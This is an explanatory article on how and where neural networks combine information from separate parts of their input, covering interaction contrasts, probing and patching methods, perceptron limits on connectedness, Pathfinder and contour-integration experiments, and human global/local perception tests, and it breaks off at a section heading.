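# Where a Neural Network Combines Information from Separate Parts of Its Input

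## What it means for a network to integrate separate regions

In a neural network, integration means combining information from separate parts of the input. A network that labels a photograph receives many thousands of pixel values and returns one answer, so along the way it has to combine evidence that started far apart, such as an ear in one corner and a tail in another. A network that reads a sentence may likewise have to connect a subject to a verb ten words later. Research on what networks can and cannot do with purely local evidence goes back at least to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on machines that decide from many small views of a picture. Later researchers have mostly asked where in a trained network the combining happens, and the answer depends heavily on how they define it.

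### Layers, tokens and attention

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a layer is a set of units that each compute one number. In the simplest case, a unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. The nonlinear function is often the rectifier, ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, a network of any depth could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, plus constants.

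In a convolutional network, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below, using the same weights at every position in the image. In higher layers, the units in that window each have windows of their own, so a unit's receptive field (the set of input pixels that can affect it) grows with depth.

A transformer cuts its input into pieces and keeps one vector, called a token, for each piece. In a language model, each piece is a word or a fragment of one. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses square patches of an image instead. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch, and a classifier uses its final value as a summary of the image to pick a label. The base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token.

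Every transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head computes a set of positive weights over the tokens that add up to one, and returns a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward sublayer acts on each position separately, so it moves no information between patches. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the original transformer paper, defines it as two linear maps with a ReLU between them, applied identically at every position. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and point out that whatever a layer writes into it persists until a later layer removes it. Transformers also rescale each token's vector before it enters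 a sublayer, usually with layer normalisation, which complicates the analysis below.

So attention carries and the feed-forward sublayer combines, at least as a first approximation.

### Four questions in one

An input region is any part of the input that an experimenter can vary on its own, such as a patch or a word. Integrating two regions can mean reach, mixing, joint computation or use. Reach concerns where the wiring first allows a unit to depend on both regions. Mixing is how much a unit's value actually depends on regions other than its own. Joint computation is stricter and requires a response to the combination that is not the sum of the responses to each region. Use means that the network's output depends on the combined information.

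Joint computation requires mixing, and mixing requires reach, but neither converse holds. Using both regions is a weaker condition still, because a network can use them by simply adding their contributions.

Two experimenters could name different layers as the place where the same network integrates separate regions, and both be right, if they define integration differently. For example, suppose a two-layer transformer takes as input a class token and two patches, each blank or marked. Attention connects every token to every other, so each has full reach in layer 1. But if training left every head in layer 1 with practically all its weight on the token's own position, mixing starts only in layer 2, where an attention head gathers information from both patches into the class token. That layer's feed-forward sublayer then does the joint computation, determining whether exactly one patch is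 marked. If the classifier only has to count marks, it can read the total and give the exactly-one result zero weight, in which case the output never uses the jointly computed value.

### The two-by-two contrast

One can read reach off the wiring, and one can measure mixing by changing a region and recording what happens to a unit elsewhere. Joint computation needs a sharper test. Take two regions with two settings each, 0 and 1, hold the rest of the input fixed, and write f(a, b) for the value of interest. The two-by-two contrast is

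f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

This contrast is the effect of switching a on while b is on, minus the effect of switching a on while b is off. If f is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b, the terms cancel and the contrast is zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, base their detector of feature interactions on this quantity and show that, conversely, if the contrast is zero, an additive formula fits all four values. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, use the same contrast to compare whole networks. An alternative definition uses mixed partial derivatives, but *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) notes that typical ReLU networks do not permit them. The four-point contrast avoids this problem because it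 only requires evaluating the function at four points.

In layer 2 of the invented transformer, for example, patch 1 carries the bit a, patch 2 carries the bit b, and the class token starts at zero. If we ignore normalisation for now, the head gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third and its output map multiplies by three, so the class token receives s = a + b. The contrast of s is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the class token contains no joint computation even though it depends fully on both patches.

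The feed-forward sublayer has two hidden units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), and its output is x = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

| a | b | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| contrast | | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The output x is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one patch carries a mark. Its contrast is −2. The contrast of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the contrasts, so each hidden unit's contribution can be calculated separately. ReLU(s) has a contrast of 0 and contributes nothing. ReLU(s − 1), which is positive only when both patches carry a mark, has a contrast of 1 and a weight of −2, so this one hidden unit performs all the joint computation in the network. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) cites Minsky and Papert's old criticism that a single layer cannot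 solve exclusive-or, and shows that a hidden layer of two ReLU units can. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) states the general rule that interactions in feedforward networks arise at hidden units with nonlinear activations, and later layers propagate them to the output.

The usual way to test what an observer could read from the class token is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of internal values and applies a threshold. Before the feed-forward sublayer, the class token holds only s. A probe for a is correct when s is 0 or 2 but no better than chance when s is 1, so it classifies three of the four inputs correctly. The same is true for b. The best probe for exclusive-or also classifies three of the four correctly, because no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. A probe trained with the ordinary logistic loss would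 do no better than chance on exclusive-or, since s has the same average in both classes. After the sublayer, the residual stream holds both s and x, so a probe for exclusive-or is perfect. Probes for a and b still classify only three of the four correctly. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) produce identical values, so an observer can tell that exactly one patch carries a mark but not which one.

If two heads had copied a and b into separate coordinates instead of adding them, probes for a and for b would have been perfect both before and after the sublayer, while the probe for exclusive-or would still have improved from three in four correct to perfect. A failed probe for a therefore doesn't prove that a has not arrived. A successful probe for exclusive-or doesn't always prove that the network computed it either, because a probe with its own hidden layer could compute exclusive-or from s.

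### Where the contrast misleads

The contrast depends on which settings we compare. The table uses settings 0 and 1, which give ReLU(a + b) a contrast of zero. With settings −1 and 1, the four values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the contrast is 2. The zero in the table is therefore consistent with Tsang and colleagues' use of this function as their example of an interaction.

The contrast also depends on the rest of the image. Suppose a unit computes whether the number of marks among three patches is odd. The contrast for two of the patches is −2 when the third is blank and +2 when it is marked. Averaged over images, these signed values would cancel to zero, even though the function consists entirely of interaction. Li and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values. Tsang and colleagues square the contrast and average over only two contexts, the original input and a neutral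 baseline, because trying every combination of the other features would take too much computation. Their method misses interactions that appear only when the context is part original and part baseline.

Attention can combine information as well as carry it. Elhage and colleagues show that a head is a linear operation as long as its attention weights stay fixed, but those weights depend on the contents of the tokens. Suppose a head copies b from patch 2, splitting its weight evenly between the patches when patch 1 is blank and putting 0.9 on patch 2 when patch 1 carries a mark. Its output is 0.5·b in the first case and 0.9·b in the second, so for b = 1 the contrast is 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.4. The head combines the two patches because patch 1 controls how much of b gets through. This happens without a feed-forward sublayer, so a search confined to those sublayers would miss it.

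Normalisation is harder to judge. It subtracts a token's mean and divides by its spread, so every coordinate depends on all the others. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the operation is nonlinear and builds exclusive-or from linear maps and normalisation alone. The construction rotates the four input points by 45 degrees, flattens them onto a horizontal line just above the origin, projects them onto the unit circle and reads off the height. The two points that stood for equal bits land at the top of the circle, and the other two land lower down on either side. So normalisation can do joint computation, but presumably it more often produces a contrast that means little. For example, if a token holds the vector (a, b, 1) and is divided by its length, the first coordinate is 0.707 when only a is on and 0.577 when both are, which gives a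 contrast of −0.13. This contrast arises because the second mark lengthens the vector, so the division shrinks the first coordinate more, and not because anything compares the two patches.

The same problem arises at the end of the network. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "cat", relative to the only alternative, is the additive function −6 + 4a + 4b. The probability of "cat" is then about 0.002 with neither region on, 0.119 with either one, and 0.881 with both, which gives a contrast of +0.645. If the constant is −2 instead of −6, the contrast is −0.645, and if it is −4, the contrast is zero. A hard threshold at zero distorts the sums even more, because the first is positive only when both regions are on, and the second whenever at least one is. Tsang and colleagues use the class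 logit as their f. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer differences between logits, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

Exclusive-or is a safer case than most because no increasing change of scale can make it additive. Marking patch 1 raises the output when patch 2 is blank and lowers it when patch 2 is marked. An increasing change of scale preserves this reversal, but in an additive function, a given change to one region always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other region contains. A contrast without such a reversal may disappear on another scale, so anyone reporting one should state the scale they used.

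### Probes, ablation and activation patching

The contrast detects joint computation at a chosen unit, but it doesn't show which unit to choose or whether the network uses the result. Researchers mostly use three general methods to determine these.

A probe can show that a simple classifier can read information at a layer, but not that the information originated there. Because the residual stream keeps what a layer wrote, exclusive-or in the example would remain readable in every later layer unless something erased it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for refusal in language models, where a good probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer but not that the layer computes it. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives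 counterexamples in both directions: a signal can help a decoder because it shares a hidden cause with the response, and a true cause can be useless to a decoder that already has access to a later step in the same chain. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, where a direction in the model's internal space had a very strong effect under intervention but could tell two tasks apart with an accuracy of only 0.540, against an average of 0.825 for random directions. Because that gap is within the scatter of the random directions, it is safer to conclude that the causally important direction was no better than an arbitrary one than that it was reliably worse.

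In ablation, the experimenter removes or blocks a component by overwriting its values, then measures what changes. The replacement values can be zeros or the component's average values over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If performance drops, the network depended on the component, at least on those inputs, but the drop doesn't show which role the component played. In the exclusive-or example, deleting either the attention head or the hidden unit ReLU(s − 1) destroys the answer, though the head only transported the bits. Ablation can also understate a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect. Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat a successful ablation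 as the effect of one chosen intervention, not yet a unique localisation.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal values with values from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its internal values. Next, it processes a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one internal value with the stored one and checks whether the model outputs "Paris" again. The experimenter can replace a layer, a neuron, or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) stresses, a subspace that doesn't align with any single neuron. Because the two prompts differ in one respect, patching can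 trace that difference alone, which ablation cannot do.

The direction of copying affects what a patching experiment shows. Heimersheim and Nanda work through an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Copying corrupted values into the clean run breaks the answer at the word vectors, the head and the neuron, because the circuit needs all of them. Copying clean values into the corrupted run restores the answer only at the neuron, whose clean value already contains everything the earlier steps contributed. Restoration therefore shows that the information has been combined by that point, but not where it was combined. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly cautions that patching does not by itself show that a component's own parameters implement the capability. Heimersheim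 and Nanda suggest corrupting only "Nobel" or only "Peace" to narrow down which component depends on which word. Together with the fully clean and fully corrupted prompts, these form a two-by-two contrast.

Patching results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers that recall facts in the language model GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with random noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping in a similar name instead gave a barely noticeable peak, two to five times lower. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal operation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a clean value may not fit the corrupted context around it, and that redundant circuits can hide each other's effects. It recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states.

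Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probes and patching pointed to different layers of one network, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid. A probe on the class token predicted the count with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching in the class token from another image changed the network's answer only in the last layers. The counted objects' tokens predicted the count poorly in the middle layers, yet moving one object's token from a two-object image into the same object's place in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers these tokens predicted the count very well, but patching them had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token in the middle layers, and that later additions override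 an early patch. The result comes from one trained network and a very artificial task, though they report the same pattern across 20 image pairs.

Counting is also an additive task. A linear classifier can pick the right number from a plain sum s by giving each candidate k the score k·s − k²/2, which is highest for the k nearest to s. The experiment is therefore evidence about mixing and use, but it doesn't show whether this network computes anything jointly on the way to the count, because Huang and Chang did not measure a contrast.

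## Connectedness and the limits of local detectors

Counting shapes takes only addition, but many other questions about a picture take more. The oldest theory of integration is about which questions addition can answer. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Papert asked what a machine can conclude about a whole figure by adding up evidence from small parts of it, and they expanded their answer into the book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their central example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece.

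### Machines that add up local evidence

In their theory, a picture is a grid R of squares, each black or white, and |R| is the number of squares. A figure X is the set of black squares. A predicate is a yes-or-no function of the figure, such as "X is connected" or "X has more than ten squares". The machine has a set of detectors, each of which is itself a predicate φ that depends on only some of the squares and returns 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight α, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

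ψ(X) = 1 if Σ α_φ·φ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

This is called a perceptron, after the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine. A detector may compute anything from the squares it covers, but the final step must be a weighted sum. The theorems hold for every choice of weights, so no training method can get around them.

A detector can be "local" in the width of the region it covers or in the number of squares it depends on. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each detector covers a region no wider than some distance D, which is small compared with the picture. The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it with detectors that each depend on at most k squares, and those squares may lie anywhere in the picture.

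Some properties that look global have a low order. A figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, so convexity can be tested with detectors that each cover two squares and their midpoint, which makes its order at most 3. The predicate "has exactly M black squares" has order 2. Give each black square a weight of 2M − 1 and each pair of black squares a weight of −2. A figure with n black squares then scores 2Mn − n², which reaches M² only when n = M.

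A diameter-limited perceptron can even recognise triangles, using two sets of detectors. One set counts corners. The other has a huge weight and responds to loose line ends and anything else that isn't blank space, a straight edge, solid black or a corner. Only a single triangle or a blank picture then scores below 4, because every closed figure with straight sides has at least three corners.

### Four figures that defeat any local detector

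No such trick exists for connectedness. Consider, as an example, a figure with three long horizontal bars. At the left end, one black square joins the middle bar to either the top bar (a = 0) or the bottom bar (a = 1). At the right end, another black square joins the middle bar to either the top bar (b = 0) or the bottom bar (b = 1).

```
a = 0, b = 0    a = 1, b = 0    a = 0, b = 1    a = 1, b = 1
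###########     ###########     ###########     ###########
#.........#     ..........#     #..........     ...........
###########     ###########     ###########     ###########
...........     #..........     ..........#     #.........#
###########     ###########     ###########     ###########
two pieces      one piece       one piece       two pieces
```

Let S(a, b) be the weighted sum that a diameter-limited perceptron computes for each figure, and make the bars longer than D. No detector then covers both ends, so each detector's output depends on a, on b or on neither. S is therefore additive in a and b, so its two-by-two contrast is zero:

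S(1,1) + S(0,0) = S(1,0) + S(0,1).

To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron needs S(1,0) and S(0,1) to be above θ, and S(0,0) and S(1,1) to be at or below it. Then S(1,0) + S(0,1) would exceed 2θ and S(0,0) + S(1,1) would not, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. Minsky and Papert proved the theorem with four figures of the same kind. Increasing D doesn't remove the limit, because the same argument applies to figures with longer bars.

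The same arithmetic shows that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise a picture with exactly one black square. If two distant black squares each raise the score above the threshold on their own, both together raise it further. Yet this predicate has order 2, because a detector that can cover two distant squares can lower the score when both are black.

### How fast the order grows

The order of a predicate can be as large as |R|, the number of squares in the picture. To decide parity, which is whether the number of black squares is odd, a perceptron needs at least one detector that depends on every square. The proof uses masks, which are detectors that return 1 only if all the squares in some set are black. Any detector that depends on k squares equals a weighted sum of masks with at most k squares each. Exclusive-or, for example, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Shuffling the squares doesn't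 change parity, so if a perceptron computes parity, averaging its weights over all shuffles gives another perceptron that computes it, with the same weight on all masks of the same size. A figure with n black squares satisfies "n choose j" masks of size j, which is a polynomial of degree j in n. If no detector depends on more than k squares, the perceptron's score is therefore a polynomial in n of degree at most k. The score must be at or below the threshold for n = 0, above it for n = 1, at or below it again for n = 2, and so on up to n = |R|. It therefore crosses the threshold |R| times, and a polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must equal |R|.

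The weights needed for parity also become very large. In the exact formula, masks of one, two, three and four squares have weights of 1, −2, 4 and −8. For a picture of 10 by 10 squares, the largest weight has a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁹. Minsky and Papert proved that the weights must grow roughly this fast in any perceptron that uses masks and keeps a fixed margin between odd and even. Storing the weights would take more memory than listing all the figures with an even number of squares.

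For connectedness, Minsky and Papert built a picture with 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares. The odd-numbered rows are black and the m even-numbered rows can contain anything, so the figure is connected exactly when every even-numbered row has at least one black square. If connectedness has order k, averaging the score over all rearrangements of the squares within each row gives a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, x_m, the numbers of black squares in the even-numbered rows. Suppose the i-th of these rows has (t − (2i − 1))² black squares, for whole numbers t from 0 to 2m. One of the rows is then empty whenever t is odd, but none is when t is even, so the figure alternates between connected and disconnected and the averaged score crosses the threshold 2m times. Its degree in t is at most 2k, so k is at least m. The picture has about 8m³ squares, so the order of connectedness grows at least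 as fast as the cube root of |R|. In a note added in proof, they raised this lower bound to the square root, which is proportional to the side of a square picture.

### A local count that can pass for connectedness

One topological quantity escapes these limits. The Euler number of a figure is its number of pieces minus its number of holes, and a machine can compute it from windows of two by two squares:

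Euler number = black squares − adjacent pairs + full 2×2 blocks,

where two black squares are adjacent if they share an edge.

| figure | squares | pairs | blocks | Euler number | pieces | holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid 3×3 square | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| its middle column removed | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| its centre removed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| its centre removed, plus a separate square | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

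The number of connected pieces in a picture minus the number of holes, called the Euler number, is a sum of local counts, although neither number is one by itself. *Perceptrons* proves that functions of the Euler number are the only topological predicates whose order stays bounded as the picture grows.

If a figure has no holes, its Euler number is its number of pieces. A perceptron that returns 1 when the Euler number is below 2 therefore correctly decides whether any nonblank figure without holes is connected, although none of its detectors covers more than four squares. If an experiment tests a network on random blobs, half in one piece and half in two, and none of them has holes, the network could score perfectly by only adding up tiny windows, without computing anything jointly over longer distances. Testing it on the solid square and the figure in the last row would reveal this, because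 they have the same Euler number but only the square is connected. The four figures with the bars would also reveal it, because each has 35 squares, 34 adjacent pairs and no full blocks, which gives an Euler number of 1 whether the figure is in one piece or two.

### More layers, or more time

The theorems cover one layer of limited detectors followed by one sum, and Minsky and Papert acknowledged that they knew little beyond that. They considered machines in which each detector is a weighted sum of the whole picture with a threshold, as in a network with one hidden layer. Such a machine solves parity with about |R| hidden units. The first unit tests whether the figure has more than zero squares, the next whether it has more than one, and so on, and the output adds them with alternating signs. For connectedness, they conjectured without proof that the number of units would have to approach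 the enormous number of closed curves one can draw on the grid. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues, who had helped to revive multilayer networks, called Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning misplaced.

The matter was still open in 2000, when Wang reviewed it in *On Connectedness*. Hidden units in an ordinary multilayer network receive input from the whole picture, so order is no longer the obstacle, and Wang asked how many units and how much training the network would need. The number of connected figures grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so a network can be trained on only a tiny fraction of them. Since nobody had reported a multilayer network that recognised connectedness, Wang thought it reasonable to expect the old limitation to apply to these networks too. That argument is weak, because networks learn to recognise dogs from a tiny fraction of all possible dog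 photographs. Success depends on whether the network can represent a procedure that works for figures it has never seen.

A network can test whether a figure is connected using only local steps. It marks one black square, then in each layer marks every black square that touches a marked one. Once the marks stop spreading, the figure is connected if every black square is marked. The number of layers has to match the longest route the marks must take, which can be about n²/2 in a winding figure on an n-by-n grid. A recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, can do this with a single set of weights, given enough time. A network with a unit for every pair of squares could join routes end to end, doubling their length at each layer, so its depth would grow only with the logarithm of the route's length. However, it would need an enormous number of units and connections.

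Minsky and Papert regarded connectedness as inherently serial. They gave an algorithm that scans the grid and, whenever it enters a black region from outside, follows the boundary. If it returns to its starting point without passing any square that came earlier in the scan, it has found a new piece, so the figure is disconnected. The algorithm only has to remember two positions, which takes about 40 bits for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 squares.

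Wang's own solution was a recurrent network of oscillators, one per square, which alternate between an active and a silent phase. Each oscillator on a black square excites those of its four nearest neighbours that are also on black squares, so all the oscillators in one piece soon become active together. A global inhibitor keeps different pieces from being active at the same time. The inhibitor switches on once per cycle for every piece, so dividing its total active time by that of an average oscillator gives roughly the number of pieces. Wang set the threshold between one piece and several at 1.6. In simulations on a 30-by-30 grid, the oscillators for a drawing of a cup synchronized within the first cycle, and those for the written word "cup" separated into three groups, one per letter, within two. The network can tell apart only a fixed number of pieces, but connectedness only requires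 distinguishing one piece from more than one. The result shows that local coupling and time are enough to detect connectedness, but Wang designed the connections by hand, so it doesn't show whether a network would learn this solution.

### Pathfinder

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, trained networks on a version of the problem called Pathfinder. Each image contains two white circles, two long dashed curves and several shorter ones as distractors. In half the images, the circles are at the two ends of one long curve, and in the other half, one circle is on each long curve. The network has to classify whether a path connects the circles. The three datasets have paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, and each contains a million images of 150 by 150 pixels.

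The task contains the four-figure problem. Suppose curves A and B both run from left to right, with one circle at the left end of A or B and the other at the right end of A or B. The answer is yes exactly when both circles are on the same curve. It therefore has a non-zero contrast, so no weighted sum of detectors narrower than the gap can produce it. The Euler number doesn't help, because moving a circle to the other curve changes neither the number of pieces nor the number of holes.

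Linsley and colleagues designed a recurrent layer for this task, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU). At every timestep, its units excite and inhibit each other within a window of 15 by 15 positions, and some of these signals multiply a unit's activity instead of adding to it. With 8 timesteps, a single hGRU layer came close to perfect accuracy on all three datasets. Removing either the additive or the multiplicative signals made it perform worse. The layer needed at least 4 timesteps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 for paths of 9 and 8 for paths of 14. This pattern is consistent with a signal spreading along the curve, and people also take longer to answer when the ends of a curve are further apart. But each timestep also widens the area that can influence a unit, so the runs with fewer timesteps may have failed because that area was too small.

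Feedforward networks of similar size did badly. Those with one convolutional layer did best on the 6-dash paths and were at chance on the longer ones. Three layers were enough for 9 dashes, except with the smallest windows. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest windows came close to solving the 14-dash set, and it learned slowly. Residual networks, which are very deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, failed with 18 and 50 layers but succeeded with 152. The 152-layer network had nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU.

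Linsley and colleagues also tested three feedforward networks of a kind that labels every pixel of an image, and all three solved every dataset. Each used VGG16, a network with only 16 layers, as its front half, and had 200 to 400 times as many parameters as the hGRU. So the task requires neither recurrence nor extreme depth, though recurrence can solve it with far fewer parameters. The number of layers alone doesn't predict which feedforward networks succeed. The amount of training also matters. Most networks were trained on two passes through the images, and the residual and pixel-labelling networks on four, so a network that failed might still be able to represent the solution.

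### Pathfinder as a sequence, and path-following in 2026

Later researchers turned Pathfinder into a test for models that process sequences. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes a version in which the model receives a 32 by 32 image row by row, as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. A harder version, Path-X, uses 128 by 128 images, which give sequences of about 16,000 pixels.

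A transformer can combine information from any part of the input in its first layer, yet it tends to do poorly on this version. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) links the difficulty to how the model represents position. If each position has its own learned vector, the model starts with no information that a pixel is next to the one directly below it. For a 64-by-64 image, it has to learn 4,096 unrelated position vectors. Building each position from a row vector and a column vector reduces that number to 128 and suits the task better. Suitable pretraining also helps the model with separate vectors. These transformers therefore did poorly because they lacked a way to learn which pixels are neighbours, not because their connections were limited.

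Large vision-language models still had difficulty following paths in the spring of 2026. *TraversalBench* (2026), which asks models for the exact sequence of points along a path, found that many could trace long stretches correctly but went wrong at crossings. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) similarly describes models leaving the chosen path where they could continue along a nearby one instead. These tasks require more than the yes-or-no answer Pathfinder asks for, so a model that fails them might still succeed at Pathfinder. The results do suggest that the models can link neighbouring segments but have trouble staying on one path over many links.

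*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests models on visual tasks based on parity, using problems longer than any in training. Models that took repeated local glimpses and updated an internal state after each one could handle the longer problems. Recurrence was one of two conditions for this, and the other was how the model gathered its information. Minsky and Papert's serial program for parity works in much the same way, visiting one square at a time and storing only whether the count so far is odd or even.

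### Contour integration without recurrence

Contour integration is a related ability to link separate edge elements into one extended line. Neuroscientists have long explained it by connections between neighbouring neurons or by feedback. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether a network with neither can do it. Their images are 512 by 512 pixels and contain 256 small striped patches on a jittered 16-by-16 grid. In half of the images, 12 patches line up to form a path. Each of these images has a partner with the same patches in the same places, except that the 12 have random orientations.

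Doshi and colleagues attached a linear classifier to each layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for recognising objects. With random weights, no layer reached 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. After training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the best layer reached 68 percent. When they further trained the whole network on contours, accuracy peaked at 94.3 percent in the deeper layers. A classifier attached after the second convolutional layer still reached only 59.6 percent, so even training on the task itself did not make the early layers sufficient.

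To find out why depth helped, Doshi and colleagues built PinholeNets, versions of AlexNet with the same number of layers but much smaller receptive fields. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has a receptive field 195 pixels wide.

| network | receptive field (pixels) | contour detection |
|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 | 57.0% |
| PinholeNet P31 | 31 | 61.8% |
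| PinholeNet P33 | 33 | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195 | 88.8% |

The PinholeNets classified photographs nearly as well as AlexNet, as do BagNets, which also rely on small patches, so generally poor features don't explain the gap. Reading from a later layer whose units cover the entire image hardly helped the two smallest PinholeNets, whose convolutional units can cover at most one striped patch. A pretrained vision transformer can combine information from the entire image from its first layer, yet it scored only 58 percent with a linear classifier on its class token, though Doshi and colleagues didn't train the transformer itself on contours.

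They conclude that contour integration doesn't require lateral connections or feedback. The evidence is convincing for their task, but the conclusion doesn't extend to connectedness. A linear classifier on the fifth layer is practically a diameter-limited perceptron, a weighted sum of detectors that each cover a bounded region. The striped patches are about 32 pixels apart, so a straight contour of 12 is some 350 pixels long, and no unit in that layer covers all of it. The four-figure proof shows that such a classifier could not decide connectedness in images larger than the regions its detectors cover. It could detect these contours at 88.8 percent because it can add up evidence from separate parts of a contour. Two neighbouring patches line up by chance fairly often, but five or six in a row hardly ever do, and a contour contains several such runs.

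Doshi and colleagues tested for simpler strategies by shifting the contour's patches sideways by up to 8 pixels, which preserves their spacing and similar orientations but breaks their alignment. Accuracy fell almost to chance, which rules out a network that only detects similar orientations close together. However, a network that counts short aligned runs would also lose accuracy on the shifted patches, even if it never represented the contour as one object. Images with the same number of aligned runs, scattered in half of the set and joined end to end in the other half, would show whether a network counts runs or represents the whole contour.

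## Human tests of local and global perception, applied to networks

A person or a network that recognises a figure may have relied on the whole arrangement or on a few informative parts, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Psychologists designed images in which the parts and the whole vary separately to distinguish the two in people, and researchers have since shown many of these images to neural networks. A network can pass some of these tests by adding up local evidence, so how strongly a result supports integration depends on the test's design.

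### Large letters made of small ones

Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, showed people large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H built from small S's. The large letter is the global level and the small letters are the local level. In the first two experiments, people responded to the spoken name of a letter while looking at one of these figures. A conflicting large letter interfered with their responses, but conflicting small letters did not. In a third experiment, people had to recognise either the large letter or the small ones. They responded faster to the large letter and could ignore the small letters while doing so. When they had to respond to the small letters, a conflicting large letter slowed them down. Navon took this as support for the idea that people analyse the overall structure of a scene before its details.

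The global advantage depends on how the figure is shown. Navon's follow-up, *The forest revisited* (1981), names the figure's visual angle (how much of the field of view it covers) and its position on the retina as the most prominent factors. According to Kimchi (2015), the advantage is unlikely for figures wider than 7 to 10 degrees, and less likely when people know where the figure will appear.

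Rezvani, Katanforoush and colleagues (2023), in *Global and Local Visual Processing*, measured response times for large circles and squares that each consisted of 12 small circles or squares. They ran two experiments with 14 people each. Across both experiments, people took an average of 693 milliseconds to respond to the large shape and 822 to the small ones, and a conflict between the levels added 28 milliseconds. When people compared the figure with a plain shape, the advantage for the large shape was no longer significant at 7.5 and 9 degrees of visual angle. When they compared two such figures with each other, it held at every size from 3 to 9 degrees. Changing the size of the small shapes relative to the large one, which varied the figure's sparsity, had only a small effect. Response times differed by 121 milliseconds between the tasks, almost as much as between the levels, so there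 is no single human value for a network to match.

### Arrangement in faces

Andrew Young, Deborah Hellawell and Dennis Hay described the composite-face effect in 1987. They joined the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. People find it harder to identify the top half when the two halves line up to form a new face than when one is shifted to the side. The top half is identical in both cases, so the bottom half must affect how people see it.

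The Thatcher effect is named after Margaret Thatcher, whose photograph Peter Thompson used to demonstrate it in 1980. An upright face looks grotesque if its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but the same change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. Psychologists cite this difference as evidence of configural processing, in which the response depends on how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present.

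### Navon figures and blur

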